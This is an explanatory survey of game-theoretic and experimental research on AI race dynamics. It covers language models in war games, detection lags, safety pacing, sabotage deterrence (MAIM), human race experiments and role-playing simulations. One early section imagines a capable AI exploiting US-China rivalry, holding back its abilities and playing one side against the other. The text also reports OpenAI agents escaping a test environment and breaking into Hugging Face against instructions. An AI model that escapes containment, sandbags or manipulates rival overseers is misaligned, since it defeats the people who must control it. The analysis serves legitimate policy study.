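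More participants can be an advantage in diplomacy. Turobov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, objects to describing AI politics as a contest between Washington and Beijing. An analysis of 1,041 policy documents from international bodies, including the UN, the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, found these bodies converging on similar priorities, such as accountability and data protection. When one forum is blocked, governments can use another. This is encouraging for rules about how people use AI. But most of the governments in these forums don't control frontier developers, so their agreement on transparency won't stop a lab in California or Hangzhou from speeding up.

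### When the third party is an AI

Some scenarios include AI systems as players. In the payoff models, loss of control is a chance event. A capable system with its own goals, however, would respond to what people did. It might benefit from their rivalry, because developers in a hurry would give it more access and check it less carefully, so it would have reason to want the race to continue.

An AI could be in the position of the weakest shooter in a three-way duel. While the United States and China each see the other as the main threat, neither concentrates on the AI. The AI could also offer one side help against the other, or hold back its abilities until both were weaker. An agreement between the two governments would leave out a party that wanted the agreement to fail.

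The same logic could bring the American and Chinese governments together. Players in a truel aim at the strongest opponent, so if their leaders came to see an uncontrolled AI as stronger than either country, the two governments would share a target. Today's systems aren't players of this kind, but the agents that escaped from OpenAI's test environment show that a system can act against its developer's instructions without a rival ordering it to.

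### What language models do with more rivals

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had language models play one of these games, in which each player chooses in every period to attack or do nothing. From best to worst, the outcomes for each player are attacking a peaceful opponent, mutual peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while peaceful. An attack ends the game, so players can't retaliate. Otherwise the game ends after ten periods, but the players don't know this.

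Four models each played 20 games of each version. The share of games that ended in war rose from 65% (52 of 80) with two players to 81.3% (65 of 80) with three. Chupilkin interprets the rise as support for the theory that a world with several powers is less stable than one with two.

Some of the rise would happen even if nobody behaved differently, because there is one more player who might attack. Peace lasted in 35% of the two-player games. If players decide independently, each stays peaceful with probability √0.35, or 59%. Three such players would all stay peaceful in 0.59³, or 21%, of games, so war would break out in the other 79%, which accounts for almost the entire increase.

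But the models differed so much that this average is misleading. Anthropic's Sonnet never attacked in the two-player games, while GPT-5 almost always went to war. Doing the calculation separately for each model gives a lower prediction:

| Model | War with two players | Predicted with three | Observed with three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 99% | 100% |
| Gemini | 90% | 97% | 100% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 88% | 95% |
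| Sonnet | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Average | 65% | 71% | 81% |

By this measure, having more possible attackers explains about 6 of the 16 points. The other 10 suggest that a third player made the models more aggressive, and the share of players who attacked did rise from 49% to 62%. However, about three-quarters of those 10 points come from Sonnet, which went to war in six of its 20 three-player games, and six games played by one model are weak evidence for a general effect. Having more possible attackers is still a real danger, even if no player becomes more aggressive.

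Letting two players talk cut the rate of war from 65% to 42.5%, which fits the theoretical result that non-binding messages can help. Chupilkin didn't test whether talking also works among three players, where a promise has to convince two listeners.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, used a version of Han and colleagues' race with two to five players. Two small OpenAI models played the larger races, 180 in all, and chose unsafe development this often:

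| Number of players | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| Four | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| Five | 21.9% | 84.0% |

Neither model became steadily less safe as the number of rivals grew. In separate two-player races, GPT-5-nano was unsafe about 14% of the time and GPT-5.4-nano about 55%. Pham and colleagues did not match these races to the larger ones, so the large apparent effect of a third player on GPT-5.4-nano may have other causes. Adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, so the researchers don't claim to have isolated the effect of the number of players.

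The instructions affected the models' play far more than the number of rivals did. When Pham and colleagues described a company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious, unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. When tested, a different small model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time. If the models in the experiment also lost track of who was ahead, their play would be weak evidence of how a third competitor changes a race.

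## Whether a breach can be seen and answered in time

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, start from this exchange and ask why coordination is so hard. No court can make both the United States and China keep a promise to slow down, and no law yet binds the American labs to one. The parties have to enforce any such promise themselves, by noticing a breach and responding before the cheater gains too much.

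### How much the future has to matter

Suppose two developers play the prisoner's dilemma every month with the payoffs used earlier: 3 each if both hold back, 2 each if both race, and 4 for a developer that speeds up alone. Each follows a strategy called a grim trigger, holding back until the other speeds up and then racing forever. Let δ be the weight a developer gives to next month's payoff relative to this month's.

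A developer that keeps the agreement gets 3 every month, which is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. One that cheats gets 4 in the first month and 2 in every month after that. Keeping the agreement is at least as good when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ ½

In general, if *R* is the payoff from mutual restraint, *T* the payoff from cheating and *P* the payoff from mutual racing, the condition is δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*). A developer that values next month's payoff at 95% of this month's (δ = 0.95) meets this condition easily, but several features of the AI race make it harder to meet.

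Slow detection can break the agreement. If the rival takes *k* months to respond, the cheater gets a payoff of 4 in each of those months, and the agreement holds only if δ*ᵏ* ≥ ½. At δ = 0.95, it survives a delay of 13 months but not 14.

If cheating also brings a one-time gain worth 10, the longest delay the agreement can survive falls to five months. If the gain is worth more than 18, the value of six months of mutual restraint, the agreement fails even when the rival responds after one month. A decisive advantage would be even worse for the agreement, because no rival could then punish the winner.

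The agreement also fails if everyone knows when the race will end. If the last month is month 24, neither developer has anything to lose by cheating then, so both will. Good behavior in month 23 then earns no reward, so both cheat in that month too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month. An uncertain end avoids this, but it makes the future count for less. If there is a 10% chance each month that the race ends, δ falls from 0.95 to 0.855, and the longest tolerable delay falls from 13 months to four.

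A stag hunt doesn't unravel in this way, because even in the final month a developer does best to hold back if its rival holds back. Developers in a stag hunt still need to see what their rivals are doing, but mainly for reassurance.

### Keeping pace with safety

Every round of the monthly game is alike. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh's later paper, the danger depends on how far capability is ahead of safety. Two firms each choose a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment, and a firm's capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold represents progress in alignment research or institutional readiness. It rises at a fixed rate *g*, which is slower than the growth in capability of a firm at full speed.

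There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits, and the risk rises or stays level as the more capable firm moves further past the threshold. Pausing does not remove the danger at once, because a system above the threshold stays dangerous until safety catches up.

Each firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. Fudenberg and Koh compare two plans. Under the racing plan, both firms always go at full speed. Firms following the pacing plan race up to the threshold if they are level with each other, then move along it at speed *g*. If they are slightly above it, they pause. If one firm is ahead, the follower races to catch up, and the leader chooses the best moment to wait for it.

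Which plan can last depends on the hazard:

- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms race, and permanent pacing is not an equilibrium.
- Between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, both plans are equilibria.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

For example, suppose full-speed development raises a firm's own profits by 40% a year and lowers its rival's by 30%. Suppose also that safety advances at half that speed, and that the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. The firms then race if the hazard is below 5% a year. Between 5% and 20%, they may race or slow down. Above 20%, a leader gains by slowing down at least briefly, even if its rival never does.

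The lowest range is a deadlock, since both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together. The middle range works like a stag hunt. Whenever both firms would gain from pacing in this example, they can sustain it, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma played once. Each firm sees at once what the other is doing, so the threat of racing is enough to hold them to the agreement.

Faster safety progress makes pacing easier. If safety advanced at three-quarters of full speed instead of half, the limits of 5% and 20% would fall to 2.5% and 10%. In the LessWrong model, by contrast, safety research made an agreement harder to sustain by lowering the chance of catastrophe. Here it also lets a careful firm go faster, so the firm gives up less by being careful. Both effects are plausible, and which is larger depends on whether safety work mainly makes racing less deadly or mainly makes safe development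 faster.

The firms also have to pause early enough. With a hazard of 10% and future profits discounted at 20% a year, evenly matched firms will pause if safety can catch up within about 2.3 years. If it would take longer, they prefer to keep racing despite the danger. So both may be unwilling to keep an agreement that they would have kept a few years earlier.

### The gap between internal and public models

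Labs keep stronger models in-house than the ones they release, so Fudenberg and Koh also consider a case where each firm sees its rival's progress only after a fixed lag. A firm that breaks the agreement can race unseen for that long. Its rival then starts racing too, but can only match the cheater's speed, so the cheater keeps its lead until disaster strikes.

With the same invented growth rates as before, their formulas give these limits:

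| Hazard above the threshold, per year | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 6% | 5 months |
| 8% | 16 months |
| 10% | 28 months |
| 15% | 5.9 years |
| 20% or more | Any lag |

Firms can tolerate a longer lag when the technology is more dangerous, because a cheater would also suffer from the disaster it makes more likely. The limits seem long because a 40% rise in profits over a year is slow by the standards of AI. If every rate in the example were ten times as high, each limit would be a tenth as long. In the case corresponding to the 6% row, a rival would have to notice a breach within about 16 days.

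This version of the model assumes that a system creates danger only once the firm deploys it. But the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face escaped from a test environment, so a hidden system can do harm even before deployment. Quick detection makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it. Both firms racing is an equilibrium whatever the detection lag, so each firm must still expect the other to pace.

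The paper names METR-style embedded evaluators as one way to shorten the lag. They can do this only if they are free to report to the lab's rivals, or to someone the rivals trust.

### When more information makes things worse

In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can never restart. If two rational firms see each other's decisions immediately, neither goes beyond a certain level of technology. At that level, a firm left alone in the race would rather stop than continue, so either firm can stop first and be sure the other will follow. The argument also works with more than two firms, because each firm that stops knows the rest will see it. But if news of a stop travels slowly enough, racing forever, which makes disaster certain, becomes an equilibrium.

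Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm fears its rival may be the kind that never stops. To end the race, one firm can stop first and hope the other follows, or both can stop on an agreed date. Faster detection makes it safer to stop first, because a rival willing to stop will do so sooner. But it makes the agreed date less reliable, because each firm is more tempted to keep going briefly and stop only after confirming that the other has stopped.

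In one numerical example, each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that the other is rational. If a stop takes more than 2.3 periods to detect on average, the firms can stop together. If it takes between 0.56 and 2.3 periods, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. Below 0.56 periods, firms become willing to stop first. Better monitoring can therefore end an agreement to stop, and a new one becomes possible only once monitoring improves further.

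This is a weak argument for secrecy. With the example's numbers, the problem arises only if each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational between roughly 7% and 12%. Above that range, being the first to stop becomes worthwhile before the agreed date breaks down. A small improvement in monitoring may not help governments that trust each other very little, and they may need a large one.

An older dispute about transparency concerns a different kind of information, namely how capable each rival is. Armstrong and colleagues found that such knowledge can make a race more dangerous, and Emery-Xu and colleagues found that this depends on how decisive a small lead is. An early draft of their paper, Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, puts a number on this. They measure decisiveness by *m*, and a team whose performance is ahead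 by *x* wins with probability

1/(1 + e^(−*mx*))

The parameter *m* sets how reliably the leading team wins. In an example with strong enmity, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when *m* is greater than 6. At *m* = 6, a team that is ahead by 0.1 units of performance wins 65% of the time, and a team ahead by 0.5 units wins 95% of the time. A team gains 1 unit by giving up safety completely. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, *m* is infinite, so the team with even the slightest lead always wins.

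The draft suggests that AI would be more decisive if progress comes from adding computing power to known methods than if it depends on finding new ideas. The leading American labs keep overtaking one another, which suggests that small leads are not yet very decisive. That could change if AI systems start to improve themselves quickly, and publishing exact capabilities would then be riskier.

These models also have only one round, so nobody can use the information to catch a cheater. Enforcing an agreement requires knowing whether each lab is keeping to the limit, but not necessarily how strong its best model is. An evaluator could confirm that a lab's research is below an agreed ceiling without disclosing how far below or what methods the lab uses. This would give rivals most of the reassurance of full disclosure, with less of the information that might tempt them to cut safety. A lab close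 to the ceiling could still infer that it is probably not far behind its rivals.

### Trading technology for restraint

In most agreements to slow down, the follower worries that it will stay behind forever. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a pact that offers the follower something in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power while checking that they don't build weapons.

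Two states do research over a series of periods. Each discovery brings ordinary benefits and has some chance of being the breakthrough to transformative AI, which gives the winner a lasting gain and the loser a lasting loss. Research can also cause accidents that hurt both. Under the pact, the follower stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the follower an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the pact, both race.

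The follower gets new technology without paying for research, and the leader has already tested what it shares. The leader no longer has to worry about losing the race, and both face fewer accidents. But the gap has to be the right size. In one example, the outcomes are:

| Gap, in discoveries | Follower | Leader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Would rather race | Accepts the pact | Race |
| 2 | Accepts the pact | Accepts the pact | No race |
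| 3 or more | Accepts the pact | Would rather race | Race |

Stafford and Trager describe a Goldilocks effect, in which sharing technology prevents a race only if the gap between leader and follower is neither too small nor too large. A follower only one discovery behind has too good a chance of winning to give up, while a leader three ahead fears the follower too little to share anything. The effect arises when ordinary AI advances are valuable enough that even a distant follower would keep doing research. If they are worth less, a large enough gap prevents a race, because either the leader still shares technology to avoid the follower's accidents or the follower drops out on its own.

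Higher stakes can make the pact easier to sustain. If the loss from coming second falls from 4 to 1 in the same example, the pact fails whatever the gap, because the leader has less to fear from a race and never finds it worthwhile to share.

Paying the follower to stay out is simpler but can fail where sharing technology succeeds. The follower does no research and receives no technology, so it falls further behind each year. Eventually the leader can stop paying without any risk that the follower will catch up. The follower foresees this and plans to start racing just before then. The leader foresees that too and plans to stop paying earlier still. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, so the deal collapses. Sharing technology keeps the follower close enough to punish a leader that breaks the deal.

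The pact can sometimes work even if one side can't monitor the other. In one version, the follower can do research in secret, but has reason not to if the breakthrough is far away, or if accidents, which would expose the research, are likely or damaging. In another version, the follower can't see the leader's discoveries, so the leader shares them on a fixed schedule. This version is more fragile, because an unlucky leader may have nothing to share when a discovery is due, and the follower can't tell bad luck from cheating.

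No one knows how to convert America's lead over China from months into discoveries, the unit the model uses, so no one can say whether the lead is in the range where America would offer a pact and China would accept it. If China is now too close to accept, export controls might widen the lead enough to change that, but if China is already far enough behind, they might remove America's reason to offer a pact. Export controls also withhold the kind of help that the pact would provide.

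The larger difficulty is that China, as the follower, would have to accept that the United States will reach transformative AI first, in return for older technology. Chinese leaders who expect the winner to impose its will on them would probably refuse. The pact also doesn't slow the leader down. It removes one racer and makes accidents less frequent, which allows the leader to be more careful, but a separate rule would have to require that care.

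### Deterrence by sabotage

A fourth option, besides racing, being cautious alone and making an agreement, is to threaten to wreck any project that gets too close to superintelligence. AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

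The argument, as *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates it, starts from what states would do anyway. A superpower would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project before letting the rival turn its lead into permanent dominance. The sabotage might be a covert operation to ruin a training run, a cyberattack on a data center or, in the extreme case, physical destruction. If each side knows that the other will sabotage its project, neither gains by rushing to build superintelligence.

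MAIM needs much less trust than a treaty. Each state has to believe only that the other doesn't want to be dominated, not that it is well-meaning or worried about losing control of AI. Large AI projects also look vulnerable, because a training run needs thousands of chips to work together for weeks or months, and an attacker needs only one way in. Katzke and Futerman treat the danger of such an attack as a reason not to race, while MAIM uses it to stop a race. MAIM also includes measures to keep the danger under control, such as announcing in advance how each side would escalate, building data centers away from cities and letting rivals see enough of them to avoid panic.

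Sabotage could work even when the danger of AI is too low for ordinary restraint. In the LessWrong model with a 5% chance of catastrophe, A gains 0.5 by building while B holds back. If B can stop the project 75% of the time, and A loses 0.25 when its project is wrecked, A's expected payoff from building is 0.25 × 0.5 − 0.75 × 0.25, or about −0.06, so A is better off not building.

But B also has to be willing to attack. If B holds back and lets A build, it expects −1.40. If it attacks, it expects a quarter of that, −0.35, minus any losses from the attack itself and from retaliation. If it builds its own system instead, it expects −0.45. Attacking is therefore the better choice only if those losses are below 0.10. If sabotage worked 90% of the time, B would accept losses of up to 0.31. So a threat to attack is hard to believe if the attack would rarely work or could start a war, even when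 the state making the threat has a great deal to lose.

### Objections to sabotage, and the replies

According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), deterrence requires clear red lines that each side can monitor and has communicated to the other. One red line could be training a model with a certain level of skill at cyberattacks. The state making the threat must be able and willing to carry it out, and the target must weigh losses and gains as expected.

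Critics doubt that AI has lines of this kind. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, accepts the basic picture of the rivalry but finds the red lines unclear and impossible to monitor, and the threat's credibility questionable. AI systems become more capable gradually, without a visible event like a nuclear test, and often surprise their own developers, so a company can cross a line without knowing it.

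The analogy with nuclear deterrence is also loose, as AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out. Mutual assured destruction depends on retaliation, so a state only has to recognize that it has been attacked. Under MAIM, a state has to recognize a dangerous project and act before its rival succeeds. If it waits too long, it may no longer be able to respond, and if it acts too early, it attacks an ordinary data center.

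Defenders can reply that the line doesn't have to be exact, because a state that is unsure how much its rival will tolerate may stay well short of it. This works against a cautious government, but a vague line also encourages small steps, none of which seems worth a war. The two governments could reduce the problem by basing the line on something easier to see than capability, such as the size of a computing cluster, but that line would match the danger less closely.

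A state could make its project harder to answer by splitting a training run among several sites or moving it underground. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) expects a deterrence regime to be temporary, because better hardware and algorithms will keep reducing the resources a dangerous project needs, but it acknowledges that deterrence could provide more time to solve technical safety problems. A regime that lasted five years would be valuable if researchers used the time well, but much less so if states spent it preparing to race.

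Sabotage is also hard to attribute. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* lists this among the ways AI lacks the features that made nuclear deterrence effective. Training runs also fail for ordinary reasons, so a developer whose run collapses may blame a foreign government that did nothing, or may miss a real attack and start again. Covert sabotage is less likely to cause a war because it is deniable, but for the same reason the target may not know it has been punished, and then it won't learn to stop.

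Open attacks risk escalation. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes that destroying data centers would be a dramatic step up from present relations between the United States and China, and that most past sabotage took place in wartime. Many data centers also serve customers, so an attack on a training run could shut down businesses and hospitals. The best reply comes from *Against racing to AGI*, which accepts that deterrence raises the risk of escalation but points out that an unrestrained race does too. If states would attack a rival on the verge of superintelligence anyway, it is safer for both sides to know in advance what would provoke an attack.

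The same paper also warns that states policing each other with AI would want systems that strongly favor their own side, and that building such systems might make AI more likely to seek power for itself.

If the United States and China keep disabling each other's projects, a third country can catch up. For now, no other country has developers near the frontier, and the two powers could threaten a newcomer together. But each new competitor adds a program to watch, a government that might mistake an accident for sabotage, and a possible culprit when a training run fails. MAIM seems best suited to a world with two superpowers and few large projects, and would become less reliable as cheaper methods of building AI spread.

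Wildeford asks whether MAIM is a prediction of what states will do or a recommendation for what they should do. The prediction is plausible in a weak form, since a government that felt its survival was at stake would probably consider sabotage, but the stability of the result is much more doubtful. MAIM also doesn't remove the need for agreement, because clear red lines, escalation ladders and visible data centers all require the two sides to cooperate. It is better understood as a possible penalty for breaking an agreement than as a replacement for one.

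### What outsiders can check now

Some things are already fairly easy to verify. Anyone can test a model once its developer has released it. Large data centers need land, construction crews, cooling and a lot of electricity, so a government can find most of them. Stafford and Trager argue that large-scale cheating would also require hiring and purchases that others would probably notice, and that a little cheating might not ruin a pact.

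It's much harder to know what a data center is doing, because the same chips can train a stronger model, run safety experiments or answer customers' questions. Checking whether a lab obeys a limit on the share of computing power it spends on frontier research therefore takes someone inside the company, as Anthropic's outside evaluators are, who can see its records and understand them.

New ideas are the hardest to track. An algorithm that makes training twice as efficient has the same effect as doubling the number of chips, and it can fit in a short file. No satellite or electricity meter would reveal it. Interviews with staff, protection for whistleblowers and spying might, but none is reliable.

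Some promises are therefore easier to enforce than others. A limit on building very large data centers would be the easiest to check from outside, though checking it would reveal little about how labs use the ones they have. A promise to test before release would be harder to check, a cap on research speed harder still, and a ban on particular lines of research the hardest. The employees who signed the open letter in July asked for help developing the tools for pacing, which suggests that people inside the labs don't consider the existing ones adequate.

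Verification between the two countries lags behind verification within the United States. The 2026 talks produced a dialogue and a channel for reporting accidents, but gave neither government the right to inspect the other's data centers. Each must still rely on its own intelligence services, whose findings it may not want to reveal. That is a problem for any agreement with automatic penalties, because a government that won't show its evidence can't easily convince others that a breach took place.

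The faster AI advances, the sooner inspectors must detect cheating. At the present pace, a lab that cheats undetected for two months gains at most two months of extra progress. If AI made research ten times as fast, the lab could make 20 months of progress at today's pace in those two months, more than twice the largest current estimate of the American lead over China. An evaluator inside the lab who noticed within a week would limit the gain to about 70 days of progress at today's pace.

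## How people behave in simulated races

The players in formal models know the payoffs and choose whatever serves them best, but real people misjudge odds, copy each other, and sometimes cooperate when, in theory, they shouldn't. Nobody can run a controlled experiment on AI developers, so researchers have put volunteers, professionals and language models into simulated races.

### A race for two pounds

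In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired strangers online as rival companies. In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development at the same time. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe development also earned more immediately. Against a safe rival it earned 2.4 units, compared with 1 for safe development, and against an unsafe rival it earned 2, compared with 0.6. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so nobody could plan to cheat in the final round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

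After the race, only the winner risked a setback, which would wipe out everything they had earned in it. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's choices that had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had been unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything.

For players who make the same choice in every round of an average race, which lasts nine rounds, the formulas in the paper give these expected earnings:

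| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

The first row is a deadlock and the other two are stag hunts. At the two higher levels of risk, two players who trusted each other would do far better by always playing safe.

The main analysis covered 2,888 choices that 338 participants made after the first round. Participants played unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. At the 90% maximum, a winner who played unsafe 56% of the time had about an even chance of losing everything.

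Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting data, and the predictions failed. They expected less unsafe play at 90% than at 60%, but the difference was negligible. They also expected participants' taste for risk to affect how they played. Each participant first picked one of six gambles, ranging from a certain payment to a coin flip between almost nothing and a large sum, but this choice did not predict their play.

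The higher rate of unsafe play in the 10% group is weak evidence that people respond to risk. The researchers added that group after seeing the first results, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. Once the analysis adjusts for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between the groups are no longer statistically significant.

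The experiment also had no group without a rival, so it shows that people in a race take large risks, but not how many of those risks they would have taken anyway. The stakes were also tiny, and someone who will gamble a £2 prize may be much more careful with a company or a country.

### Copying the rival, falling behind and starting badly

After the registered predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. This exploratory analysis is useful for finding new hypotheses, but some of the patterns will be due to chance, so they need testing on new data.

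The clearest pattern was that players imitated their opponents. If a player who had just played safe had a 50% chance of switching to unsafe when the opponent had also played safe, that chance would rise to about 65% in the main model when the opponent had played unsafe. In the preregistered model, which accounts for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, it would rise to only 57%, and the effect narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Part of the apparent imitation may therefore be pairs settling into a shared habit.

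The paper's title refers to falling behind, but the evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe choices is weaker. When both players had just been safe, each step behind raised a player's odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, and even this result is barely statistically significant. When the player had just been unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed, with slightly more unsafe play from players who were ahead. A simpler analysis, which assumes that race position has the same effect whatever the two players had just done, shows no sign that players who were behind took more risks.

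People who began with an unsafe move also tended to be somewhat less safe later. This could mean that an unsafe start leads to more unsafe moves, or just that some people are bolder than others in a way that the gambles didn't measure.

Together, these patterns explain only a small part of what people did. Of these, imitation matters most for AI policy. If developers cut safety partly because they have just seen a rival do it, proof that a rival is being careful could help stop the cuts from spreading. But the researchers warn against treating their estimates as causal, because each choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the race.

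### Cheating once, then copying

Many participants started unsafe and then responded to their opponent. Han's earlier models had reciprocators that start safe, but none that start unsafe. The new paper adds this strategy, called "Conditionally Antisocial Safe", which plays unsafe in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move.

Against someone who always plays safe, a player using this strategy gains half a step in the first round, plays safe from then on and wins the prize. In a nine-round race, only one choice is unsafe, so the player's risk of a setback is 10% even at the 90% level. The player can expect about 99 units, compared with 59 for one who plays safe throughout. Always playing safe is therefore never an equilibrium in this game once the new strategy is available.

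A player using the new strategy is unsafe in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. When it faces a reciprocator, the two take turns being unsafe, and the player that started it is ahead only after an odd number of rounds. Two players who both use the new strategy do much worse, because they keep copying each other's unsafe moves and neither ever plays safe.

The researchers simulated a population in which players tend to switch to whichever of these strategies has earned more. Always being unsafe does best at 10% risk, starting unsafe and then copying does best at 60%, and starting safe and then copying does best at 90%. But when players reliably switch to what earns more, the simulation predicts almost no unsafe play at 90% risk, whereas real participants were unsafe more than half the time. The simulation came close to the data only when the researchers assumed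 that players respond weakly to earnings. The new strategy describes an aggressive opening that many people did use, but the simulation doesn't explain how often people were unsafe.

The result at 90% also depends on a setback hurting only the winner. A reciprocator facing a player who is always unsafe stays half a step behind for the whole race and earns about 17 units for certain, while the winner, who will probably suffer a setback, expects about 12. If a developer lost control of a superintelligence, the company in second place would suffer too. We can't tell from this experiment whether people would then be more careful because their choices could ruin everyone, or less careful because they would bear only part of the damage.

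### Two governments and two companies

Role-playing games give up most of this precision to include things that experiments leave out, such as diplomacy, theft and war. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising, which three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

Players form four teams. Two are the American and Chinese governments, and the others are technology companies such as Microsoft, Alphabet, Tencent or Baidu. A turn represents about two years. Each team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything from a treaty to a blockade, and decides which AI research to pursue. It can keep either choice secret. Teams commit to their plans without knowing what the others will do, and a facilitator works out the results, sometimes by rolling dice.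 The most advanced research leads to AI that could change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys such a system, another roll helps decide whether it is safe.

Most sessions had 8 to 12 players. They came from AI companies, insurers, think tanks, universities and training courses. Five sessions took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk. In at least ten sessions, more than half of the players already worked in AI development or governance. So the players knew much more about AI than the general public, but they were mostly young, well-educated Europeans and North Americans, including those who played China's leaders.

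Races were the normal outcome, and companies almost always raced each other when research was public. In most sessions, governments also competed by supporting their companies with funding, contracts or partnerships. In a large minority, governments competed directly, usually after taking control of a company. Blocs typically formed along national lines. Players on the Chinese government and company teams often spent most of the session at the same table, although nobody had told them to work together. American companies also usually sided with their government, but they were more likely than Chinese companies to act without its knowledge.

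The companies talked to governments at length about safety but neglected it in their own research until near the end, when they turned to it in a hurry. When a team was about to deploy its most powerful system, facilitators almost always asked whether it wanted to wait because of safety concerns, but no team ever did.

This is striking because many of the players worried about AI in real life. But the deaths in a game aren't real, and a team that waits may never see how the story ends. Real companies have already shown more restraint than these teams, at least with weaker systems, as OpenAI did with its two pauses.

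### Why late deals failed

Many races ended in negotiations between the two blocs, most of which failed. The teams had little time left and usually couldn't find terms that both governments would accept. Some had stolen research from each other earlier, which probably made agreement harder. One company might also have done far more safety research than another, and by then it was too late to share the results and adapt them to a different system.

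When governments did agree to slow down or to develop the technology together, facilitators could ask each team in secret whether it would comply or cheat. The more work the teams had put into verification, the harder it was to cheat. Usually at least one team with a large research program cheated. The players probably knew roughly when the session would end, which gave them less reason to keep their promises. The sessions may therefore exaggerate how quickly real agreements would collapse.

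In quite a few sessions, the trailing bloc attacked to stop the leader from finishing. It usually used cyberattacks or military force, though teams used nuclear weapons in a few sessions. Katzke and Futerman warn of this danger in *The Manhattan Trap*. The trailing bloc feared that the winner would control its future, so it often attacked even when the leader had taken safety seriously.

In the sessions that went well, governments recognized the danger early, built trust over several turns, and signed agreements with strong verification. Some paused before anyone reached human-level AI, which gave researchers time to check that their systems were safe. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also came to think it critical that each side promise to leave the other's government and values alone if it won, but they say they don't know what would make a winner keep that promise. In almost every session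 at least one team championed safety, but that was never enough by itself.

The facilitators had a lot of influence over these results because they designed and ran the game, judged the players' actions and wrote the paper. They designed the game so that companies would outpace governments unless the governments acted early, so the frequency of races partly reflects the rules. They also made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, though they were later surprised by how realistic it looked. They completed written records for only 17 of the 43 sessions, so claims that use words such as "most" and "usually" are based largely on memory.

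The game is therefore poor evidence of how likely a race or a war is. It better shows where an agreement might fail, because the players repeatedly met problems that a simple payoff table leaves out. A treaty that looks good in September can fail in the last hour because nobody arranged inspections, or because one side has stolen the other's research. Heads of government would have professional advisers and far more time than the players, but also voters, rivals at home and real armies.

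### What language models choose

Leaders may also ask AI systems for advice. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on 1,535 short scenarios, each based on one of six simple games. In one scenario, the head of machine learning at an AI company must decide whether to delay a release to finish safety work or rush it out, while a competitor makes the same decision. The model answers separately for each side, without seeing the other answer.

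The models reached the outcome with the highest total payoff for the two players 61% of the time. Both sides cooperated in 77% of the chicken scenarios, 57% of the stag hunts and 47% of the prisoner's dilemmas. The averages hide huge differences between models:

| Model | Both cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma | Both cooperate in a stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 84% |
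| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 26% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% |

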